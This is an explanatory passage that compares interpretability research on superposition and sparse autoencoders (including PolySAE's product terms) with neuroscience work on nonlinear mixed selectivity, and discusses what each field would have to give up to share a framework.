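h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₁f₂w₁₂ + …

Superposition depends on the number of features and how much their directions overlap. Nonlinear mixing depends on the terms that multiply features together, and on whether the directions of those terms add dimensions that the single features lack. The decoder in *PolySAE* has both single-feature terms and product terms. So does the regression that neuroscientists use to detect nonlinear mixed selectivity, but they know the values of the variables in advance.

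Interpretability researchers who adopt this framework would have to accept that a sum of features can be an incomplete description. Klindt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a blue triangle next to a red square. Adding up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue square next to a red triangle, so a purely additive code cannot tell the two scenes apart. Neurons that respond to particular combinations of colour and shape could distinguish them.

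Black and colleagues also argue that researchers could not predict which later neurons exceed their thresholds from a complete dictionary of features alone, because each combination of features interferes in its own way. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to study combinations as well as individual features, without assuming that every interaction is an error.

Neuroscientists would have to give up a different assumption. They usually expect fewer hidden factors behind a population's activity than there are neurons, as He and colleagues note. In a common framework, they would treat the variables in an experiment as a small sample of what the neurons represent and accept that some mixing does not help a readout. They would also need to know how often features occur together outside the laboratory, which they cannot learn from a balanced experiment.

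He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists try sparse autoencoders and that interpretability researchers study how polysemantic neurons make a system flexible. Autoencoders seem most promising for recordings made with varied natural inputs. In a small factorial experiment, the dictionary an autoencoder learns could just list the conditions. The monkeys' memory task has 24 conditions, and a dictionary with one entry for each could reproduce the average activity perfectly without having an entry for any object or task.
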